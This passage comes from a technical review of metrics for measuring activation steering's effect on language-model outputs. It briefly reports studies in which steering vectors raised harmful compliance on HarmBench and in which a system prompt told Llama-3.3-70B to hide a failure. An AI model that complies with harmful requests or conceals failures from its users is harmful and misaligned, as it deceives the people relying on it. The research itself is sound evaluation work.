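Another method rescales each list separately and gives a probability of zero to any token missing from it. KL is then infinite in at least one direction whenever the lists differ. JS stays finite but can be much too large. For edit C at k = 3, it is 0.149 nats, compared with 0.067 for merged lists and 0.062 for the full distributions. For edit B at k = 1, the lists have no token in common, so JS is at its maximum of 0.693 instead of 0.0017.

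Chen and colleagues used this second method to study reasoning failures. They compared top-50 lists from consecutive steps of the same unsteered response and used the highest value to predict wrong answers. With JS alone, the score for Llama-3.2-1B was nearly constant and barely better than chance at separating right from wrong answers. They suggest that JS had saturated because consecutive lists shared few tokens. Adding entropy to the score improved the predictions, and the results then changed little between lists of 20, 50 and 100 tokens. Baseline and steered lists for the same text should share more tokens than lists from consecutive steps, so JS is less likely to saturate with weak steering. It could still saturate with strong steering, when the lists have little in common.

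Both methods rescale the probabilities, which hides any shift of probability between the list and the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the top 50 tokens hold 0.95 of the probability under the baseline. Steering scales them all down by the same factor, to a total of 0.50, and spreads the removed probability so thinly over the other tokens that none enters the top 50. After rescaling, the two lists are identical. The overlap is 1, the flip rate is 0, and every divergence computed from the lists is 0, but the true forward KL is at least 0.49 nats. A sampled token would come from outside the top 50 half the time, compared with 5% of the time under the baseline.

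The remedy is to keep the original probabilities and add one entry, "other", for the total probability of all tokens outside the merged list. Grouping tokens never raises a divergence, so the result is a lower bound on the true value. For edit C at k = 3, the bound is exact because the edit reduces the probabilities of tokens 4 and 5 by the same factor. If an interface returns only two separate lists, the probability of a token missing from one list is unknown, but it can't exceed the lowest probability on that list.

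The missing tail can also be estimated from the top K logits. Narashiman and colleagues kept those logits, fitted their straight line in ln r to them, and used the line to fill in all the lower ranks. They compared the reconstructed distribution with the true one in 39,520 contexts from four models.

| K | Mean KL | Mean JS | Mean share of probability misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0731 | 0.0215 | 0.0715 |
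| 200 | 0.0479 | 0.0145 | 0.0518 |
| 500 | 0.0266 | 0.0083 | 0.0325 |

These errors are small compared with strong steering effects but large compared with weak ones. Even at K = 500, the mean KL from reconstruction is about four times the KL of edit B and more than 20 times the average effect in Duan's experiments. Errors in the baseline and steered reconstructions might partly cancel, but the study did not test that.

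The method also recovers only the probability at each rank, not which token has it. That is enough to estimate entropy but not KL or JS, which need each token's probability under both distributions. If the interface returns true log-probabilities, the total probability of the tail is 1 minus the sum of the listed probabilities, so the fit isn't needed to find it.

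## Logit cosine and what it leaves out

Rank measures use only the order of the tokens. Logit cosine uses the raw scores behind that order, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. If z holds the baseline logits and z′ the steered logits after the same text, then

cos(z, z′) = Σᵢ zᵢz′ᵢ / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖)

where ‖z‖ is the length of z, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Some papers report the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine.

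### Cosines between other vectors

Papers on steering also report cosines between activations and between steering vectors, but neither is a substitute for logit cosine. *ScopeSAE* (2026) sets sparse autoencoder features to chosen values and computes the cosine between the final-layer activations before and after the change. It treats a cosine close to 1 as a sign that the effect is mostly limited to the intended direction.

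The final map from activations to logits stretches some directions more than others, so it changes angles. Suppose it multiplies one direction by 10 and a perpendicular direction by 1. If steering changes the activation from (1, 1) to (1, −1), the cosine between the activations is 0, but the cosine between the logits is 0.98. If steering changes it to (−1, 1) instead, the activation cosine is still 0, but the logit cosine is −0.98. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* argues that the geometry of activations should reflect how the model uses them to make predictions, and the ordinary angle between activations does not reflect this.

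*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compares the same ambiguous word in two contexts, separately computing the cosine distance between activations, the cosine distance between the logits they produce, and the KL divergence between the resulting distributions at each layer.

Replacing an output measure with an activation cosine can change a result. Chen and colleagues counted "deep-thinking" tokens using JS divergence, and the count correlated with accuracy at 0.869 and 0.895. When they instead used the cosine between each layer's activation and the final layer's, the correlations fell to 0.633 and 0.172. They kept the other settings the same, so part of the drop may again come from a threshold chosen for JS.

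A cosine between two steering vectors compares the interventions, and a researcher can compute it without running the steered model. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) uses the cosine between a steering vector and a concept vector to adjust steering. Fixing that cosine at 0.8 for every prompt lowered the average best-case result from 73.3% to 67.2%. Such a cosine can help a researcher choose an intervention, but it does not measure how the intervention changed the output.

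### The arbitrary constant

Logit cosine doesn't detect positive rescaling of the logits. Edit A doubles every logit, so the original and edited vectors point in the same direction and their cosine is 1, although the entropy falls by 0.354 nats and the forward KL is 0.159 nats.

Adding a constant to every logit can change the logit cosine, even though it doesn't change the softmax output. The log-probabilities of the six-token baseline are valid logits for it. Adding 5 to each leaves the distribution unchanged, but the cosine between the original and shifted vectors is −0.53. Read literally, that would mean steering had roughly reversed the model's preferences.

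Subtracting each vector's mean before taking the cosine removes the problem. The result is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of logits, which does not change when a constant is added to every logit in either set. The next table compares this correlation with the cosine of uncentred log-probabilities, which code computes if it applies log-softmax and then takes the cosine.

| | Uncentred log-probabilities | Centred logits |
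|---|---|---|
| Baseline with 5 added | −0.53 | 1 |
| Edit A (sharpen) | 0.993 | 1 |
| Edit B (swap the top two) | 0.9996 | 0.998 |
| Edit C (promote token 6) | 0.899 | 0.525 |

A large offset shared by both runs hides differences between their logits. If both sets of logits had a mean of −10, the raw cosine for edit C would be 0.993.

Real models have such offsets. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, show that the mean logit equals the dot product of the final activation and the mean output embedding, where a token's output embedding is the vector the model uses to compute its logit. They trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters using several methods to control the logits. The mean logit stayed near zero with their own methods and settled at negative values with two common alternatives, yet at each model size the methods'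 best losses were within 0.01 of each other. The raw cosine could therefore differ between two equally good models just because they were trained differently. Steering can also move the mean logit, because it changes the final activation.

One line of code can centre the logits of each run. The *further comments* on the TransformerLens library describe another method, which centres the output weights once so that every later set of logits has a mean of zero. The two methods are normally equivalent, but not in Gemma 2, which passes its logits through a function that keeps them between −30 and 30. Adding a constant before that function changes the probabilities, so the logits have to be centred after it.

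Many models have extra rows in their output weights that correspond to no real token. These entries count as much as any other in both the mean and the cosine, even though their total probability in Xu's models averaged below 3 × 10⁻⁷. Leaving them out removes a contribution unrelated to the prediction. Logits that code has masked with a large negative number should also be left out, since a few of them can push the cosine to almost 1 regardless of the other logits.

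### Cosine as a measure of preference order

Logit cosine ignores overall scale. A value of exactly 1 means that one centred logit vector is a positive multiple of the other, so steering kept the model's ranking of tokens. At any lower value, the ranking may have changed.

When the logit cosine is below 1, a higher value doesn't necessarily mean that the token ranking changed less. Edit B changes the most likely token but has a cosine of 0.998, while edit C keeps the same most likely token and has a cosine of 0.525. Adding 10 to token 1's logit would keep all six tokens in their original order, but the cosine would be only 0.72.

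A rank correlation measures changes in token order directly. Spearman's correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, is 1 for edit A, 0.94 for edit B and 0.66 for edit C. On a full vocabulary, however, it gives a move among improbable tokens as much weight as the same move at the top. With 100,000 tokens, lifting one token from the middle of the ranking to first place would leave Spearman's correlation at 0.99998. It should therefore be computed only over tokens that are likely under at least one of the two distributions, or replaced with a measure designed for top-k lists, such as the Kendall distance.

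### What happens in a large vocabulary

The low cosine for edit C is a result of the tiny vocabulary. Consider a model with 100,000 tokens whose logits have a standard deviation of 2. The squared length of its centred logit vector is 100,000 × 4 = 400,000. Raising one logit by 3.27, as edit C does, adds a change with a squared length of about 10.7. For a small change at right angles to z,

1 − cos ≈ (squared length of the change) / (2‖z‖²)

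which gives 10.7 / 800,000, or 0.000013. The cosine is 0.99999. If the token started at a probability of 0.01, the change would still raise it to 0.21 and still produce a forward KL of 0.193 nats.

Two other changes to the same model show how little the cosine depends on probability:

- Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on every logit lowers the cosine by as much as the promoted token does. Its KL would average at most about 0.00005 nats, less than a three-thousandth of edit C's.
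- Suppose ten tokens hold 0.999 of the probability and steering adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to all the other logits. The cosine falls to 0.89, but if the remaining 0.001 is spread over many tokens, the forward KL is only about 0.0006 nats.

A plot of logit cosine against steering strength, with the cosine axis running from 0 to 1, would clearly show the harmless change but not the important one. Plotting 1 − cos on a logarithmic axis at least makes small values visible.

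Rounding in bfloat16 then matters again. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart. If most of the raw logits fall in that range and the rounding errors in the two runs are independent, rounding lowers the cosine by about 0.00008 in this example, six times as much as the promoted token does.

### Equal weights for unequal tokens

Xu analyses this problem for a related quantity, the logit distance, which is the squared length of the change in the centred logits. Writing δᵢ for the change in token i's logit and V for the vocabulary size, the logit distance is

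D = (1/V) Σ (δᵢ − δⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens. The variance approximation to KL, in the pair form described earlier, is the same sum with different weights:

KL ≈ ½ Σ pᵢpⱼ (δᵢ − δⱼ)²

D gives every pair of tokens equal weight. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about five billion pairs, and nearly all of them consist of two tokens the model would hardly ever produce. KL, by contrast, depends mostly on pairs of plausible tokens.

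In Xu's example, "cup" and "glass" each have probability 1/2. Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives a logit distance of 2ε². At ε = 0.5, three changes with nearly the same logit distance compare as follows.

| Change | Logit distance | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "cup" up by 0.5, "glass" down by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.120 |
| "cup" and "glass" both up by 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0 |
| Two one-in-a-million tokens, one up by 0.5 and one down by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0000003 |

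Only the top row alters what the model would write, raising the probability of "cup" from 0.50 to 0.73.

KL and the logit distance D become proportional as the distribution flattens, because the product of probabilities approaches the same value for every pair of tokens. Xu shows that if the softmax temperature T is very high, KL multiplied by T² approaches D/(2V). Logit distance therefore tracks the change in the prediction well only when all tokens have nearly equal probability.

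### Small movements with large effects

Xu tested whether this matters in real models by changing the final activation in directions that the output map amplifies least. A singular value decomposition of the map gives perpendicular directions in activation space, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the map stretches it. Xu sorted the directions by singular value and divided them into twenty equal bands, so the bottom band holds the 5% with the smallest values.

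The ten models were seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B, and two Qwen3 models (1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters). Xu ran each model on 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens, using 512 to compute an average activation and the other 1,024 for measurement. In the measurement documents, Xu replaced the activation's component in the bottom band with that of the average activation, so the band no longer carried anything specific to the document. For comparison, Xu did the same in eight random subspaces with the same number of directions as the band and rescaled those changes to equal length.

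Logit distance would wrongly rank the random changes above the bottom-band changes by their effect on the next-token distribution. In every model, the bottom-band changes moved the logits only 0.09 to 0.29 times as far as the random changes did. But their average KL was several times as large, for example 3.5 times in Qwen3-8B and 4.1 times in Qwen3-1.7B, and they replaced the most likely token in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes.

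This happens because the leading candidates tend to differ along these directions, although the vocabulary as a whole hardly does. Xu took the difference between the output vectors of the two most likely tokens and measured how much of its squared length lay in the bottom band. A random difference would have 5% there, and the leading pair had several times that. As predicted, raising the temperature reduced the KL of bottom-band changes relative to random ones, from 3.6 to 10.4 times as much at T = 0.5 to only 0.09 to 0.30 times at T = 8. The range at T = 8 is almost the same as the ratio of logit distances.

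The disagreement is concentrated in the last few bands of directions, where KL per unit of logit distance rose steeply. In most bands, this ratio stayed within about a factor of two of its value for random changes. The pattern held on computer code, earlier in the text and in two instruction-tuned models, with one exception among 56 combinations in the equal-length comparison. Xu changed only the final activation, so a steering vector added at an earlier layer may or may not move that activation in these directions.

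### From logit distance to cosine

These experiments concern logit distance, and cosine differs from it in one respect. For centred logits,

D = (‖z′‖ − ‖z‖)² + 2‖z‖‖z′‖(1 − cos)

The first term is the change in length and the second depends on the angle. Edit A has a logit distance of 11.43, all of it from the change in length. Edit C has 8.91, of which 0.65 comes from the change in length and 8.26 from the angle.

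Like logit distance, cosine weights all tokens equally, because the angle term uses no probabilities. Both measures can also understate small logit changes that matter to the prediction. If D is small compared with ‖z‖², the angle must be small too, so the cosine is close to 1 however much the prediction changes. Cosine ignores changes in the length of the logit vector, so it can miss a change in confidence that logit distance would detect.

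It is less certain that cosine would rank Xu's changes in the same wrong order as logit distance did. That depends on how much of each change is parallel to the original logits, because the parallel part changes only their length. In one check, Xu let the model recompute its final normalization, which rescales all the logits, and then removed the parallel part of each logit change. The bottom-band changes still had a higher approximate KL than random ones in every model, so their effect was not just a rescaling. However, the check does not give the cosines.

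Duan's steering experiments offer a rough comparison. Logit-change vectors of the length seen in those experiments could lower the cosine about a hundred times as much as raising a single logit by 3.27 in the same model, but the average KL in the experiments was far smaller than edit C's.

The range of the logit changes gives a firmer guarantee than either measure. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports it when comparing two numerical implementations of the same model, along with the largest single change, the length of the change, the total variation distance and KL. The range R is the largest logit change minus the smallest, counting decreases as negative, so a shift common to all tokens cancels. By Hoeffding's lemma, KL in either direction is at most R²/8. For "cup" and "glass" at ε = 0.5, R is 1 and the limit is 0.125, just above the actual KL of 0.120. A small range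 rules out a large effect in any vocabulary, but a large range is weak evidence of one, since the extreme changes may be to tokens that don't matter.

### Cosine and KL across layers

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, report logit cosine distance and KL for the same interventions. They gave models two versions of multiple-choice questions, one asking for the correct options and the other for the wrong ones. Each prompt ended with a marker token that the model had never seen in training. They copied the marker's activations across a window of consecutive layers from a run on one version into a run on the other, and compared the output with and without the copied activations.

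They chose layers 11 to 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B for their main experiments because activations from the two versions differed most clearly there. They later compared this window of layers with three others. The table gives the mean, the interquartile range (IQR, the width of the middle half of the values) and the 90th percentile of each measure, averaged over the two directions of swapping. They write the divergence as KL(q||p).

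| | Layers 3–5 | Layers 11–20 | Layers 13–15 | Layers 25–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance, mean | 0.130 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Cosine distance, IQR | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.069 |
| Cosine distance, 90th percentile | 0.275 | 0.257 | 0.295 | 0.275 |
| KL, mean | 1.634 | 1.487 | 1.000 | 1.636 |
| KL, IQR | 1.319 | 1.198 | 0.943 | 1.317 |
| KL, 90th percentile | 6.832 | 6.253 | 3.745 | 6.832 |

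Mean cosine distance and mean KL are both largest for the earliest and latest windows. But layers 13–15 and 11–20 have the same mean cosine distance, while the mean KL is almost 50% higher for 11–20. The measures conflict at the 90th percentile, where layers 13–15 have the highest cosine distance of the four windows and by far the lowest KL.

Either blind spot above could explain this. Swapping at layers 13–15 may sometimes change the logits of many improbable tokens, which raises the cosine distance but hardly affects KL. Swapping at layers 11–20 may change the model's confidence more, which affects KL but not the cosine. Comparing entropies and the lengths of the centred logit vectors would help distinguish these explanations. Gao and colleagues do not mention centring the logits, so a shift in the mean logit could also contribute.

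The near-identical results for the earliest and latest windows also need an explanation. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, and the marker is the last token of the prompt. A swap that includes layer 28 replaces everything from which the model computes the next-token logits at that position, so the values for layers 25–28 should equal the difference between the model's predictions for the two prompts. After a swap at layers 3–5, more than twenty layers can still attend to the original prompt, so the change should be smaller. The matching 90th percentiles may reflect a measurement problem, so it is safer not to count these two windows as independent evidence that cosine and KL agree.

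A low cosine distance together with a substantial KL doesn't establish that a swap caused less collateral disturbance, though Gao and colleagues interpret it that way and favour layers 11–20 for that reason. A swap that moved most of the probability to one irrelevant token would also have a high KL and a very low cosine distance. The KL averages also depend heavily on a minority of questions. For layers 11–20, the most affected tenth of cases must account for at least 42% of the mean KL, because each of them is above the 90th percentile. The corresponding minimum for cosine distance is 24%.

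### Confidence or relative preference

Logit cosine is most useful for checking whether steering has only changed the model's confidence. If entropy or KL shows a clear change and the centred cosine is 1 up to rounding, steering has had the same effect as changing the temperature. None of the measures in the earlier sections can identify this effect on its own.

Steering can produce such a change through the final normalization, which divides the activation by its size before the model computes the logits. If a steering vector adds a component that the output map ignores, the activation grows, the normalization shrinks its other components, and all the logits move towards their mean. Xu summarizes earlier work on "entropy neurons", which write into directions that the output map ignores. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, about 80% of these neurons' effect came through the normalization.

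If the added component is as long as the original activation and at right angles to it, the cosine between the activations before and after steering falls to 0.71. Simple normalization by length then multiplies every centred logit by 0.71, which leaves the logit cosine at 1. In the six-token example, the entropy would rise from 1.33 to 1.49 nats and token 1's probability would fall from 0.40 to 0.35. The logit cosine correctly shows that the model's relative preferences are intact, despite the large change in the activation's direction.

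In a large vocabulary, a cosine close to 1 is not enough to establish that steering only rescaled the logits, as the promoted token showed. A stricter test is to multiply the baseline logits by a number a, chosen to minimize the reverse KL between the resulting distribution and the steered one, and to report that minimum KL.

| | Logit cosine | Best a | Reverse KL from baseline | Reverse KL after rescaling |
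|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 1 | 2 | 0.097 | 0 |
| Edit B | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| Edit C | 0.525 | 0.30 | 0.461 | 0.188 |

Rescaling removes all of edit A's divergence, so the whole effect is a change of confidence. It removes almost none of edit B's, although edit B's cosine is nearly 1. It removes more than half of edit C's, because flattening a distribution also raises the probability of unlikely tokens, but the 0.188 nats that remain rule out a pure change of confidence. This remainder also stays large in a big vocabulary. If edit C's six tokens held 0.999 of the baseline probability and the other 0.001 were spread evenly over 100,000 more tokens, the cosine would rise to 0.997, but the best a would be about 0.8 and about 0.37 nats would remain.

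## Choosing the prompts and token positions to measure

All five measures compare two distributions at one position in one text. A steering study computes them at many positions, so its result depends on who wrote the text, which positions it includes and how it combines the values.

### Fixed text and generated text

Teacher forcing gives the steered and unsteered models the same text, which can come from a document, either of the two models, or another model. In free generation, each model continues from its own output, so a comparison at the tenth token, for example, mixes the vector's direct effect on the prediction with the effect of any differences in the earlier tokens.

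Even without steering, different earlier tokens can greatly change a model's predictions. If the model samples two replies to the same question, and one starts with "Yes" and the other with "No", its predictions for the later tokens will differ. The divergence between two freely generated texts is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring it between two unsteered runs with different random seeds.

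Generated text still matters because users read it. A researcher can save a reply from the steered model, then run the model with and without steering over the saved tokens. This isolates steering's direct effect on the next-token distributions, measured on the kind of text the steered model produces.

### KL over a whole response

Let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities that the baseline and steered models give to a whole response y = (y₁, …, y_T) after a prompt. Each is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum over positions:

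ln [Q(y) / P(y)] = Σₜ ln [q(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) / p(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎)]

where y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before position t. The reverse KL between the two distributions over responses is the average of this sum when the steered model writes the response. For fixed earlier tokens, averaging one term over yₜ gives the reverse KL between the two next-token distributions. Later tokens don't appear in that term, so only the average over the earlier ones remains:

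KL(Q||P) = Σₜ E[KL(qₜ||pₜ)], with y₍<ₜ₎ generated by the steered model

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* derives this version. By the same argument, KL(P||Q) is the sum of the expected forward KLs on text generated by the baseline model.

The direction of KL therefore has to match the source of the text. Suppose steering acts like edit C on the first token of a two-token response. For the second token, the KL between the steered and unsteered predictions is 1 nat in both directions if the first token was token 6, and 0 otherwise.

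| Divergence | Text written by | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Baseline | 0.193 | 0.010 | 0.203 |
| Reverse KL | Steered | 0.461 | 0.210 | 0.671 |
| Reverse KL | Baseline | 0.461 | 0.010 | 0.471 |

Only the first two totals are KL divergences between distributions over whole responses. The third total hardly reflects the disagreement after token 6, because that token is rare in baseline text.

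*Minimally Invasive Steering* uses this third combination to measure deviation. On 100 prompts, with replies of up to 512 tokens, the sum averaged 47.5 nats for its own method and 162.2 for unregularized steering. Such sums grow with reply length. If every reply had 512 tokens, 47.5 nats would be about 0.09 per token.

When steering is weak, the total KL is nearly the same whether the steered or unsteered model generates the text. The probabilities of the earlier tokens change roughly in proportion to α, and per-token KL is proportional to α², so switching which model generates the text changes the total only by an amount of order α³. Small changes in the text accumulate, however, so longer responses require weaker steering for this to hold.

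### Why sampled estimates vary widely

An exact sequence-level KL would require summing over every possible response. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compare ways of estimating it from samples. The simplest is to draw M responses from the first distribution in the KL and average their log-ratios. This estimate is correct on average, but its variance is the variance of a single log-ratio divided by M, and single log-ratios can be negative or far from the mean.

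For edit B, a token drawn from the baseline has a log-ratio of 0.134, −0.134 or 0. The mean is the forward KL of 0.0067, but the standard deviation is 0.116, about 17 times as large. If a 100-token response had an independent change like this at every position, the true KL would be 0.67 nats, but an estimate from one response would be negative about a quarter of the time.

Weak steering is the hardest to measure this way. For small changes, KL is about half the variance of the log-ratio, so the log-ratio's standard deviation is about √(2 KL). Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the KL takes about 200/KL independent tokens, or about 30,000 for edit B.

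A popular alternative, proposed by Schulman in 2020, adds q/p − 1 to each log-ratio of p to q. The added term averages to zero and prevents negative values, but Amini and colleagues show that the estimator's variance can be unbounded. For a single token, adding the term reduces the standard deviation for edit B from 0.116 to 0.004, but increases it for edit C from 0.33 to 1.69, because token 6 is rarely drawn and adds 20 to the log-ratio when it is.

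Amini and colleagues instead sample only the preceding text and compute the full KL at each position. This method is also correct on average, and its variance is never higher than the simple estimate's. It needs no extra model runs because the models already compute every next-token probability. In a test comparing GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning for positive film reviews, it gave the most stable estimates. The remaining variance comes from the choice of texts, so using more prompts or responses still helps.

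### The first few tokens of a response

The effect of steering can be concentrated at a few positions. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors built from harmless data, one to make a model more compliant and one to make it answer in JSON. They measured per-token KL between the original and steered versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it on two sets of prepared responses. The first set contained harmful answers, written by Mistral-7B-Instruct, to 125 harmful requests from the HarmBench safety benchmark. The second contained harmless responses from the Alpaca instruction dataset.

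For both models and both vectors, KL was largest in the first few tokens, especially on the harmful requests, then fell quickly and settled. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the opening words largely determine whether a model refuses or complies, and that steering moves probability from refusals to compliant openings. This is consistent with tests on generated text, where compliance steering raised the share of HarmBench requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered harmfully from 2% to 38.5%.

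The choice of text may explain part of the fall in KL. The harmful responses already comply, so after a few tokens even the unsteered model is continuing an answer and is less likely to refuse. KL on prepared refusals might follow a different curve. KL at the first token avoids this problem because it depends only on the prompt. It doesn't show which tokens gained or lost probability, so the total probability of common refusal openings is worth measuring too.

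With a pattern like this, a first-token measure and a whole-response average can give very different results for the same intervention. Suppose one vector produces KLs of 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 nats at the first five tokens and 0.02 at every later one, while another produces 0.046 at every token.

| | Early effect | Steady effect |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 2.00 | 0.046 |
| Mean of first 20 tokens | 0.28 | 0.046 |
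| Mean of first 200 tokens | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Mean of first 500 tokens | 0.030 | 0.046 |

At the first token, the early effect is more than 40 times as large as the steady one. Averaged over 200 tokens, the two are equal, and over 500 the early effect is smaller. The first token is a sensible choice for multiple-choice answers, and the first few tokens are for refusals. A change of style that should last throughout the response needs an average over more tokens. A plot of KL by position shows both effects, and any reported average should include the number of tokens it covers.

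A first-token measure can also miss the effect entirely if a method adds the vector only at generated tokens. The model computes the first generated token's probabilities at the last prompt token, where such a method adds nothing, so the KL there is zero. Where a method adds the vector can also affect how well steering works. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a system prompt instructed Llama-3.3-70B to hide a failure. Adding a fixed vector at every token raised the model's honesty score from 24 to 75 out of 100, while adding it only at response tokens raised the score to 38.

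### Letting one steered token through

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* tests how much a token chosen under steering changes the next step. The experiment feeds Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a prepared text token by token and adds a vector at layer 16 at one position. The next input is either the prepared token, as in ordinary teacher forcing, or the token the steered model generated. It covers 200 samples and four positions.

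The results at the next step were very similar in the two conditions, so the paper concludes that replacing one token has a limited effect on the model's internal state one step later. But its JS divergence compares internal features, not next-token distributions. For each sparse autoencoder feature, the metric compares how often the feature is active in the model with how often it is active in a reference set of questions, then adds up the results across features. Similar feature activity does not guarantee similar next-token probabilities.

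Part of the similarity also comes from the method itself, because the calculation uses a window of four tokens and only the last one can differ between the conditions. If the steered model generates the prepared token, the conditions are identical.

The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that teacher forcing can replace free generation over a whole reply, where one different word can lead to an answer instead of a refusal. A more direct test would compute the same per-token KL on replies from the unsteered model and replies from the steered model. If the values are close, it matters little which model wrote the text for that vector and those prompts.

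### Cross-entropy under the unsteered model

Another approach is to let the steered model write freely and measure how well the unsteered model predicts the result. For a response of T tokens, the cross-entropy is

−(1/T) Σₜ ln p(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎), with y written by the steered model

If the steered model samples directly from its next-token distribution q, the expected negative log-probability of each sampled token under the unsteered distribution p is H(q) + KL(q||p), so a fall in entropy can hide a rise in KL.

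| | Steered entropy | Reverse KL | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.329 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Edit A | 0.975 | 0.097 | 1.07 |
| Edit B | 1.329 | 0.007 | 1.34 |
| Edit C | 1.530 | 0.461 | 1.99 |

With edit A, the baseline model predicts the steered text better than it predicts its own, although the two distributions differ. Low cross-entropy shows that the text is predictable to the baseline model, but it doesn't show that steering had little effect.

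*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* compares a steered model whose system prompt asks for dishonest or dismissive replies with an unsteered model whose system prompt asks for the desired behaviour. Because the prompts differ, the two distributions would differ even without steering. A lower cross-entropy can mean that steering has counteracted the bad prompt, so the measure partly reflects success at the task.

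Two other settings affect the values. The steered model sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and only from the most likely tokens. These choices make text more predictable, and they mean the formula above does not hold exactly. The paper scored only the first 50 tokens, to compare replies of different lengths fairly. Repetition that begins later would not affect the score.

Cross-entropy requires only the probability of each token that appears in the text, so it is easier to obtain than KL when an interface doesn't return full distributions. If the steered model's probabilities for the same tokens are available, subtracting its average surprise from the cross-entropy gives the simple log-ratio estimate of reverse KL per token, which has the high variance described above.

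### Neutral prompts and task prompts

Researchers can use neutral text, such as encyclopedia articles, to measure side effects and to compare steering vectors at the same KL. They can use task prompts to test whether steering works. Both sets can miss side effects on other kinds of request. Xiong and colleagues found that steering Llama-2-7B-Chat toward JSON output raised the share of harmful answers to HarmBench requests from 0% to 11.5%, although JSON formatting has no obvious connection to safety. A test on encyclopedia articles and formatting tasks might have missed this. A third set of prompts should therefore cover situations where an unexpected change would do the most harm.

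The format of the prompt matters too. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argue for testing steering in contexts similar to those where people will use it. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be more willing to accept changes to itself, then asked whether it would authorize a more formal tone. When the prompt offered "yes" and "no" as lettered options, the model chose "yes". Without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization. This single example shows that success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to open-ended ones, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

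The generated text can also hide a change in the distribution. In another test, Pres and colleagues steered the model towards immediate rewards and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. The model still wrote that it preferred "the latter option". However, the steered distribution gave "latter" and "immediate" a probability of 0.39 each, so another random sample could easily have produced the opposite answer. In the baseline distribution, "immediate" ranked below the tenth most likely token, which had a probability of 0.004. The baseline and steered top-10 lists have only three tokens in common.

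To test steering on open-ended prompts, they used teacher forcing with 50 questions per dataset. GPT-4 wrote one continuation that matched the target behaviour and one that opposed it, and they measured how steering changed the likelihood of each. They focused on the continuations where the baseline's preference was weakest, since steering has little to correct when the model already behaves as intended.

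The vector for immediate rewards lowered the average likelihood of both kinds of continuation, with a larger drop for the unwanted ones. Measuring only the gap between them would therefore have shown an improvement. Pres and colleagues note two limitations of the test. It does not use the entire next-token distribution, and GPT-4's wording may not resemble what Llama would write.

### Averages, percentiles and confidence intervals

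Averaging over all tokens gives long responses more weight than short ones. Averaging within each response first, then across responses, gives every prompt equal weight, which is usually better for measuring how steering affects a typical prompt.

High percentiles depend on how the data are grouped. In the invented example of an early effect, the five affected tokens make up 2.5% of a 200-token response. The 95th percentile across positions therefore misses the effect: it is 0.02 nats, the same as the median, while the 99th percentile is about 1 nat. Computing percentiles across prompts at each position avoids this problem and shows whether steering affects a few prompts unusually strongly. This takes many prompts, though, since with 100 prompts only one lies above the 99th percentile.

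Confidence intervals should reflect the number of prompts, not the number of tokens. Tokens in the same response share a prompt and much of their preceding text, so their KL values are usually correlated. If each response has m tokens and the correlation between any two of them is r, the variance of the overall mean is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent tokens. With 200 tokens per response and a correlation of just 0.05, the correct interval is 3.3 times as wide as one that treats all tokens as independent. One remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts, keeping all the tokens of each response together.

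The spread between prompts is not a confidence interval for the mean. *Minimally Invasive Steering* reports a KL of 47.5 nats, with a variation of ±12.9 across prompts. If that is a standard deviation, the standard error over 100 prompts is 1.29, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45 to 50. For one weak method, the paper reports 0.92 ± 1.1. Since KL can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean implies a skewed distribution, which a median and a high percentile would describe better.

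When two vectors are tested on the same prompts, the confidence interval should be calculated from the per-prompt differences between them. Some prompts produce a high KL under almost any steering, and taking differences removes much of that shared variation.

### Running the comparison at zero strength

A run at zero strength (α = 0) can reveal errors and numerical noise in the measurement. It should use the same code and steps as every other steered run, so that any divergence from the baseline comes from something other than the vector. A common source is a difference in batch size or padding, which can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore the rounding.

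This run can show zero divergence even when the noise is not negligible, because two runs that perform exactly the same operations make identical rounding errors, which cancel. Once α is above zero, even a tiny change to the activations can alter the rounding in later layers. A few runs at very low strengths can detect this. Without noise, KL should fall a hundredfold when α falls tenfold. If KL levels off instead, that level is roughly the noise floor, and effects of that size are not reliable.

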